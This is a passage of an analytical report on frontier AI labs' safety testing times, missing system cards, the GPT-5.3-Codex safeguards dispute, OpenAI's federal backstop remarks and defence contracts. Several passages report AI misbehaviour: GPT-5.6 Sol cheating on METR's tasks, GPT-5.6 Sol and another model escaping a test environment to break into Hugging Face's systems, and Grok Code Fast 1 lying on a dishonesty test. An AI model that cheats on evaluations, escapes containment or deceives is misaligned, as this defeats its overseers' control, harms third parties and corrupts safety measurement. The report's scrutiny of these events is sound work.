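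Evaluators' own statements provide more detail. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with Claude's help and spot-checked them. The table adds Criddle's figure for GPT-4 to that list.

| OpenAI model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | About six months |
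| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About ten weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers | 8 days |

The biggest drop in testing time came in 2024, between GPT-4o and o1-preview, but part of it may be due to the change of tester. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks before falling again. OpenAI reported in the o3 system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR described it as three weeks. Either figure is consistent with Criddle's report that only some testers had less than a week.

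METR still thought its time with o3 was short. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tried the model only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It expected more effort to produce higher scores.

METR's access became deeper over the same period. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier version of the model a week before release. For GPT-5, METR could read the model's reasoning and had background information from OpenAI. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI also gave METR reports of the model misbehaving inside the company. METR has not said how long it had with that model.

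OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 and later models. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to rely on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic has given outside testers equally little time. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

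The moral hazard explanation fits the three-day test poorly, because the test took place during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff may have spent far longer on testing.

Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Among the releases since September 2024 for which miclchen found figures, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received access to it four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation.

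### Why days are a poor measure of care

OpenAI's explanation about automation is plausible up to a point. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how automation can save time. METR used GPT-5 to search 385 test runs for cheating, then checked by hand only the 27 that GPT-5 flagged, according to its report. Fourteen of those runs did involve cheating.

In the testing model from earlier, OpenAI could cut testing from 26 weeks to one without increasing the risk only if automation made the tests reduce the danger 26 times as fast. With three weeks, the tests would have to work about nine times as fast. If the newer AI model also starts out more dangerous, they would have to be faster still. Automation could plausibly achieve this for a fixed list of questions, but is less likely to when experts are looking for dangers nobody has thought of, such as those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

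Some testing also happens before the final version of a model exists. Criddle reported that OpenAI often tested "checkpoints", versions saved during development, and then improved the model before release. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the finished products, while a former employee called the practice bad. Early tests give staff more time to fix problems, but they can miss abilities that the model gains afterwards.

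METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second three days later. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Most of METR's published results therefore came from after the warning, so it had less usable testing time than the official two weeks.

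Smaller steps between models also justify shorter tests. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes, about 18% longer than GPT-5. METR could draw on its earlier work and judged the new model a low-risk improvement. In 2025 METR spent roughly 57 days in total on four OpenAI releases, which is closer to GPT-4's six months of testing than the time spent on any one of them.

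A developer can also release a model in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted some cyber abilities of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to users in a "trusted access" programme. Staged release lets a company learn from a small group before exposing everyone to the risk. But a developer can call a public release a "preview" and treat its safety report as not yet due.

More testing time does not help much if the tests no longer work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that its estimated task length was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

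### Late and missing system cards

| Model | Public release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025, about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025, six weeks later |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | With the release |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | None at release |

OpenAI had the best excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025), and its o3 did better on many benchmarks. When CyberScoop asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to passages in its safety framework, published the day after GPT-4.1, that give priority to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability. Still, OpenAI published a card for the more capable o3 two days after releasing GPT-4.1, so its explanation is reasonable.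 A company might skip a report on a weaker model simply to save work, whatever its rivals or the government did.

Google's omission was more serious because Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its competitors' models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently broken promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. It wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after general release.

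In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Google replied that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. If so, Google reported its tests late, which is a smaller lapse than not running them. Nolan also describes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about equally brief.

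Google is a useful comparison because it could survive heavy losses on AI without government money. Hope of a rescue is therefore a poor explanation for its conduct, and competition is a better one. Google released the model in the same week as OpenAI's new image generator and did not mention safety in its announcement, as Transformer noted. Forbearance is also a possible explanation, since even a rich company benefits if governments don't enforce its pledges. President Trump had revoked the order on reporting safety tests two months before the release.

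xAI also released a model before its safety report. It launched Grok 4 one day after its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. Futurism quotes a researcher who wrote that OpenAI and Google at least did some testing before release and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was false that the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities. Outsiders could not tell who was right while the card was unpublished.

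xAI did publish a safety report for a later model, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use and loss of control. Three months later the company, by then operating as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 without a safety report, according to Forkast. Neither competition nor state protection obviously explains why it reported on one model and not the next. It may lack a settled routine for reporting.

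### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on time, but the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused the company of skipping safeguards. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework, a level at which a model could help cause serious harm. OpenAI applied that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

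The Midas Project says that a High rating should have triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI argued that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

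The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the rule ambiguous. In the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

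OpenAI's reading is hard to accept in full. A developer that cannot reliably measure an ability should not omit a safeguard because of weak evidence that the ability is absent, particularly after rating the cyber risk High on similarly uncertain evidence. But misreading a rule is different from deciding to ignore it, and no court or regulator has ruled on the question. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

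In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's models clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. The argument OpenAI relied on in February held for only a few months, but the break-in involved newer models, so it does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex at the time.

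OpenAI probably didn't act because it expected leniency from California. Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Even if OpenAI had been certain that California would never enforce the law, it would have saved very little. Avoiding a delay was probably worth much more, because OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day.

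### Tests completed and tests promised

A better measure than days would compare the tests a developer finished with those it had promised:

coverage = promised tests completed before release / tests promised when testing began

Automation does not distort this ratio, because each test counts the same however long it takes. The ratio must use the promises in place when testing starts, or a developer could raise its score by deleting promises just before a release.

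OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3 a day later, so METR and others had begun testing o3 while the old framework still applied. The two main kinds of misuse in o3's system card are biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For each, the old framework required OpenAI to test both the ordinary model and a version it had fine-tuned for that misuse.

| Tests for the two kinds of misuse | Promised in 2023 | Promised in April 2025 | Completed for o3 |
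|---|---|---|---|
| On the ordinary model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On a fine-tuned version | 2 | 0 | Apparently 0 |
| Coverage | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% | |

The zero is an inference from Criddle's report, published the week before the release, that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model for such tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* found the same pattern in the o3-mini card, where OpenAI gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for the newer model. If OpenAI did fine-tune o3 without reporting it, the true coverage was higher than zero.

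Either hope of a rescue or haste could explain the missing tests. OpenAI kept testing o3 for smaller failures, and reported that o3 made up answers to 33% of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. Keeping those tests while dropping ones for biological weapons would fit a company that hopes to be rescued after a very large disaster. But tests for made-up answers are easier to run than tests on fine-tuned models, which need outside experts, special data and a lot of computing power, so a company in a hurry would drop the fine-tuned tests first.

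Coverage depends on honest reporting. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety tests after any material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model covered the update, then said it had run more tests. Coverage for this promise is therefore 100% if outsiders take Google's word and 0% if they count only published results. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

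Tests that a model fails also count toward the ratio. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the same test. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework had no such exception. An outsider should therefore record whether the developer acted on the result as well as whether it ran the test. Comparisons between companies would also need a common list of tests, since a developer that promises only one can easily reach 100%.

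### Rivals' releases and government announcements

| Release | Lapse | Rivals | Government | Better supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Six days of testing by METR | No close match in the record | Reporting order still in force | Competition, weakly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Late card | OpenAI's image generator the same week | Two months after Trump revoked the reporting order | Competition, though forbearance fits |
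| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two months before OpenAI's defence contract | Competition |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Late card | Four weeks before GPT-5 | Same month as xAI's defence contract | Both fit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 the same day | A month after California's law took effect | Competition |
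| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | No card | Two weeks after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol | Under four months after the White House proposed overriding state AI laws | Both fit |

The matches with rivals' releases are closer than those with government announcements, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the leading developers release models so often that almost any date falls within a few weeks of a rival's launch. Only releases in the same week or on the same day stand out, and even those could be coincidences. Criddle's sources gave more direct evidence of competition, but they could have known about the pressure to release quickly without knowing what OpenAI's leaders expected from the government.

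If OpenAI's June 2025 defence contract had made it less careful, METR's testing time should have fallen. Instead, it rose from an average of about nine days for the three earlier models in the table (6, 7 and 15 days) to 17.5 days for the next two (21 and 14). This is a rough test, since five releases are too few to rule out an effect, and GPT-5 was a major launch that might have received longer testing anyway.

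The lapses at xAI are the hardest to explain. xAI had just won a military contract and might have felt safe from any penalty for a missing card. But it was behind its rivals in reputation and in a hurry to catch up, and it had been slow to make safety promises even before the contract. It published its first complete framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in 2024.

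## OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips. OpenAI withdrew the idea within a day, and the White House ruled out a bailout. OpenAI's earlier requests to the government show that it wanted this kind of help, but not that it expected a rescue. The connection to safety is even weaker, because a guarantee that repays lenders would not necessarily protect OpenAI's managers or shareholders if one of its models caused a disaster.

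### The remark and the replies

At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, Friar said the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Warren (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Friar said such a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing", as reported in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

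OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. According to Warren's letter, OpenAI's partners had also borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it.

That evening Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". According to Dataconomy, he reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports. He added that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes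 it could not fix.

On 24 November Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he added. "We can’t afford to go backwards." Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats the post as an early hint that the industry might need rescuing. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks said the next day that he was "puzzled" that anyone saw support for a bailout in the post, and that he still opposed one.

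Sacks's statements are compatible, because the first concerned the failure of one company and the second a retreat by the whole industry. A developer that believed both might expect no help if it failed alone but some help in a general slump. Help limited to general slumps can encourage care, as it does in Levy Yeyati and Cordella's model of banks. But OpenAI, unlike a single bank, might be able to cause the slump. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, because so many companies depend on its deals.

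### What OpenAI had asked for

Friar's remark was close to OpenAI's written policy. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) had supported federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, partly to reduce those companies' financing costs. After Friar's remark, Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the US. That is hard to reconcile with the September proposal, which would have helped the factories by guaranteeing their customers' debts.

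OpenAI had also made two submissions to the White House. In March, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for government guarantees and loans for AI infrastructure. In October, Lehane (2025) asked for loans or guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of electricity grid parts, and for a tax credit on AI data centres.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI supported | When it would pay | Who would benefit directly |
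|---|---|---|---|
| March | Guarantees and loans for AI infrastructure | Guarantees pay if a borrower defaults | Lenders and borrowers |
| March | Protection from liability and from state rules on frontier models | When a developer would otherwise face a claim or a penalty | Developers |
| September | Loan guarantees for buyers of American-made chips | If an AI company defaults | Lenders and AI companies |
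| October | Loan guarantees for manufacturers | If a manufacturer defaults | Lenders and manufacturers |
| October | A tax credit for AI data centres | When a company invests | Companies that build them |

OpenAI replied publicly that the tax credit is "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. The distinction is fair because a company gets the credit whether or not its investment later fails.

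OpenAI's request for liability protection had the clearest link to safety. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give participating companies "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. If legal damages made up half of the developer's loss in the earlier testing example, a complete shield from them would halve its testing. But the partnership would also have given the government more information about AI risks and let companies test models at secure federal sites, which might have made the models safer. In her letters, Warren asks about loans, guarantees and tax credits, but not about this request.

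A request for a guarantee is ambiguous evidence of whether a company expects a rescue. A developer certain of a rescue might see no need for a written guarantee, or it might ask for one because its lenders are less certain and will not cut their interest rates without one.

### How to measure an expected rescue

Executives' statements are the most direct evidence, especially those made before a controversy. On 17 October 2025, less than three weeks before Friar's remark, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman whether the government might end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He said this was true "whether or not they are on paper" and that he expected it to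 become true of AI. He also said he did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies.

Altman's answer suggests that he expected some form of state protection, but it leaves open what kind. Cowen had asked about insurance like that for nuclear accidents, while Altman's examples were financial crises and badly run insurance companies. In his November post, Altman rejected a bailout for commercial failure but, according to CIOL (2025), accepted a role for the state in catastrophes such as a nation-scale cyberattack using AI. His denial therefore did not rule out state protection against catastrophes, which matters most for safety.

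Executives may also encourage others to expect a bailout without expecting one themselves. Leicht thinks OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout comes, because the impression reassures investors and makes it harder for politicians to withdraw their support. Borrowing costs could show whether lenders expect a bailout.

Suppose lenders charge just enough extra interest to cover the losses they expect:

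extra interest = d × l × (1 − q)

Here d is the yearly chance that the company defaults, l is the share of the loan that lenders would then lose, and q is the chance that the government repays them. If a similar company with no chance of a government rescue pays 4 percentage points more interest than the government, and an AI developer pays 3 points more, then q is 1 − 3/4, or 25%.

The estimate depends heavily on finding a company of similar risk. If a true match would pay 3.3 points instead of 4, q falls to about 9%. OpenAI has few obvious matches. Warren's letter reports a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and hardly any other company loses money on that scale while promising to spend so much. Partners such as Oracle also owe much of the debt behind OpenAI's data centres, and their borrowing costs depend partly on their other business.

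Researchers could instead look for a change in OpenAI's borrowing costs, or its partners', after an official announcement. But lenders could have taken Friar's remark to mean both that the government might help OpenAI and that OpenAI might need help, which would push those costs in opposite directions. Suppose lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default without a rescue. If the remark raised their estimate of the chance of default from 5% to 6% and of the chance of rescue from 25% to 37.5%, the extra interest needed to cover their expected losses would stay at 2.25 points. OpenAI and Sacks also replied so quickly that markets had only about a day to react to the remark alone.

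Some market prices suggest that investors are worried about the sector. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring against a default by Nvidia, the chipmaker, had reached a record by August 2026. Investors therefore did not treat a rescue of Nvidia as certain, though they may have thought one likely, since the insurance could have cost even more if they had expected none. Nvidia is a supplier, so the price of this insurance is a poor guide to what lenders expect for OpenAI.

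Warren asked Altman how much government guarantees would reduce OpenAI's debt costs. His answer would help researchers estimate the value of a formal guarantee. A small saving could mean that lenders already expected a rescue or that they thought a default was unlikely.

Filings for public share sales are another possible source, because a company must describe the main risks to investors and might warn that government support could end or never arrive. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a standard sentence about government support would be weak evidence of what managers believe. A new warning, or the removal of an old one, would be more informative. According to the Open Markets Institute, OpenAI was still private in early 2026, which limited what investors could learn this way.

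None of these measures alone would show how much protection the people who make safety decisions, such as how long to test a model, expect from the government. Lenders' prices reflect what lenders expect, and a government can repay lenders while dismissing the managers and wiping out shareholders. The people who make safety decisions may therefore expect much less protection than those who finance the chips.

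### Why a denial may not lower expectations

A government that denies it will rescue a company may change its mind when the company is about to fail. Suppose the failure would cost the economy D, a rescue would cost C, and breaking the earlier promise would cost the government B in trust and votes. The government still does best to rescue the company if:

D > C + B

If D is $300 billion, C is $100 billion and B is equivalent to $50 billion, the government rescues the company despite having denied that it would. The denial changes the outcome only if D is between $100 billion and $150 billion. A developer that understands this will give more weight to the likely damage than to the denial.

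Sacks's reason for refusing a bailout was therefore more persuasive than the refusal itself. If four other developers could quickly take over OpenAI's customers, its failure would do less damage. Leicht gives more reasons to doubt a rescue. Other companies could use OpenAI's data centres and chips. OpenAI also employs far fewer people than the carmakers that Washington rescued in 2008 and 2009, and most of its staff are in California, which is not a swing state. The government rescued Lockheed in 1971 because of its military importance, but after an AI crash, politicians might decide that the technology was less important than they had thought.

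Leicht also thinks the White House's denial made a future bailout harder, which means a higher B. Sacks's later warnings had the opposite effect by giving developers reason to think D was large. In May 2026, after leaving his White House post, he said that stopping AI progress would be equivalent to "halting the U.S. economy", according to Fortune (2026).

A government can also protect a company without breaking its promise. Open Markets Institute separates overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees and share purchases, from covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. In a letter to Sacks on 18 November 2025, Warren asked whether officials had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not replied by late January.

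In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. A developer could take his question as a sign that officials would find its collapse unacceptable. It could equally expect closer supervision, since Schmid was urging policymakers to examine the industry's finances.

Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers…* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused in September to give AI companies a "liability shield". He held OpenAI's management responsible for its models breaking into Hugging Face, and said that developers "can slow down any time they want to". His refusal is more relevant to safety than Sacks's denial, because it concerns harm that the models do to others.

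Bessent's refusal to shield companies from future claims is also easier to believe than a refusal to bail them out. The government is tempted to bail out a company only once the company is failing, but it has to grant a shield against future claims before the harm occurs. If it does nothing, existing law applies and victims can sue. The refusal would be less reliable after a disaster, when the claims might threaten to bankrupt a company that the government wanted to keep in business.

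### Whether the backstop could have affected safety

A guarantee that repays only a developer's lenders does not directly reduce the developer's own loss from a disaster, so in the testing model it would not shorten testing. If an AI model caused a disaster and OpenAI then defaulted, the lenders would be repaid, but the shareholders could still lose everything and the managers their jobs.

A guarantee could indirectly make owners less careful by letting them replace their own money with debt. Suppose a disaster would wipe out a developer worth $50 billion. If lenders had provided half the money, the owners would lose only $25 billion and, with the other numbers in the earlier example unchanged, would prefer half as much testing. Lenders would ordinarily have reason to charge for the extra risk or insist on safeguards, but they would have much less reason to do so with a guarantee.

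This effect disappears if the developer uses the loans to buy more chips while its owners keep the same $50 billion at stake. That seems closer to OpenAI's plan, since Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a bigger risk to the company than having too much. Even then, the extra chips might let OpenAI release models sooner, which would put pressure on its rivals.

If OpenAI had been counting on a rescue and believed Sacks's denial, moral hazard would predict more care after 6 November 2025. The most convincing sign would be OpenAI completing a larger share of its promised tests for catastrophic dangers on several later models, with no change in its testing for smaller failures. Google has little need of a rescue, so it would again be a useful comparison. If Google's testing increased by the same amount, a change in regulation or testing methods would be a better explanation.

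OpenAI's published testing times cannot show whether the prospect of a federal backstop affected its safety conduct. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, the day before Friar spoke, so OpenAI had probably planned the two-week test before either the remark or the denial. The next dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, was about which safeguards the company owed, and a rival released a model the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither case shows how many hours OpenAI's own staff spent on testing or which tests managers decided to skip.

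The dates also may not mark a change in what OpenAI expected. Its managers may never have counted on a rescue, or they may have kept expecting one after Sacks ruled it out. In either case, moral hazard would give no reason to expect a change in testing that November. Internal records could help distinguish these possibilities, particularly documents in which managers weighed a release against the losses OpenAI would bear if it went wrong. Warren also asked for the dates and participants of any talks between OpenAI and the government about loan guarantees. Those details would show whether OpenAI kept seeking protection after Altman said it did not want any.

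## The 2025 defence contracts and what followed

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government never gave OpenAI a federal backstop, but becoming military suppliers may have led the four companies to expect lenient treatment. If so, their safety conduct should have worsened relative to that of other developers. A panel of outside experts graded the companies before and after the contracts, and the grades show no such decline at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. xAI's grade fell sharply, but it was already low, and most of the fall came at least four months after the contract.

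### What the contracts bought

The companies agreed to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI models carry out multi-step tasks, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The office, which manages AI for the Defense Department, wanted the workflows for uses ranging from combat to business administration. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts run for two years.

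The $200 million is a ceiling, so each company can earn at most about $100 million a year. That is 0.5% of the $20 billion a year OpenAI was taking in by late 2025, and about 0.03% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company. The money mattered more to xAI, which earned far less. xAI also announced that federal agencies could buy its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), so the contract may have been worth more as a way to reach other customers than for the money itself.

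In the testing model from earlier, the money alone should have little effect on safety. If a disaster would cost a developer a $200 million contract as well as the original $50 billion, the developer tests for 10 × ln(50.2/50), or 0.04, weeks longer, which is about seven hours. But if the contract convinced the developer that the state would absorb even 5% of its loss, the developer would cut testing by about three and a half days. A contract of this size could therefore affect safety mainly by leading the company to expect state support in a disaster.

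A supplier has some reason to expect leniency. A department whose staff use a model every day would suffer if regulators restricted that model, and secrecy could keep some failures out of public view. But the Defense Department hired four companies at once and gave its staff access to many models through shared platforms, so it could replace any one supplier fairly easily. A supplier could also lose the department's business if its model failed.

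xAI had the best reason to think that a safety failure would go unpunished. It won its contract just after its chatbot, Grok, made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted. The department had probably chosen xAI before the scandal, since government contracts usually take months to arrange. Even so, the department went ahead with the award, and xAI's rivals could draw the same conclusion from that as xAI did.

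### Military use and catastrophic risk

In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers, though it still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Critics often group these changes with the weakening of safety frameworks, as if they were all part of the same retreat.

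OpenAI's and Google's new rules on military use show that the companies had become willing to accept military customers. This is not evidence that they took less care to prevent a catastrophe, because a company that sells its models to an army may test them more thoroughly for help with biological weapons than one that refuses all military work. Both companies changed their rules months before they won the contracts, so the contracts cannot have caused the changes, although the hope of winning them might have.

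Military use can still cause grave harm, and a developer would be taking less care if it supplied a model for choosing targets while knowing that the model was too unreliable for the job. To show this, an investigator would need evidence of the model's reliability and of what the developer knew, and a change in the rules about customers doesn't provide that evidence.

### How the AI Safety Index works

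The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2025 edition appeared three days after the contracts but used evidence only up to 24 June, so it shows how the companies compared beforehand, although OpenAI had won its award about a week before that cut-off. The winter 2025 edition, with evidence up to 8 November, and the 2026 edition, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, show what followed.

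The institute's staff collect public documents, test results and news reports, and send each company a survey. In the 2026 edition they sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4 for an A, 2 for a C and 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six area scores, so improving by one full letter in one area adds only 0.17 points.

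The index may be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The French developer Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Some indicators also reward companies for supporting the institute's own causes, for example by endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

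Changes to the index make grades harder to compare across editions, which a consistently harsh panel would not do. The number of experts went from six to eight to seven, and the number of indicators from 33 to 35 to 37. One of the indicators added in 2026 covers military use, so a contractor could lose marks for its military work even if it tested its models as carefully as before. The reviewers seem to have weighed such work explicitly only for Anthropic, whose grade in that area rose anyway.

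The Future of Life Institute also admits that it often cannot tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure, because companies control most of the evidence.

### Grades before and after the contracts

| Developer | Contract | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
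| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | | | 0.33 | F |

The numerical scores are more reliable than the letter grades, because the 2026 edition lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

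Seven companies appear in all three editions. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the four contractors fell from 1.93 to 1.90, while the average for Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek rose from 0.68 to 0.89. The difference-in-differences estimate is −0.03 − 0.21 = −0.24, so the contractors lost about a quarter of a grade relative to the others. About three quarters of this comes from xAI. Without xAI, the contractors' average rises by 0.15 and the estimate shrinks to −0.06.

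The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. Between July and December 2025, the four contractors gained 0.13 points, less than the other three companies as a group (0.40) but slightly more than Meta, one of those three (0.04). The group's figure is higher than Meta's because of large rises at the two Chinese companies, which may partly reflect credit that reviewers gave for practices Chinese law requires.

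Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth, so Meta needed little improvement to climb two places. It published a more detailed safety framework and answered the institute's survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey.

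xAI's fall of 0.52 points is harder to dismiss, but it is within the range of movements elsewhere in the index. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next, with no American contract to explain either change.

Grades in the six areas show where xAI lost ground.

| Area | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | F | F |
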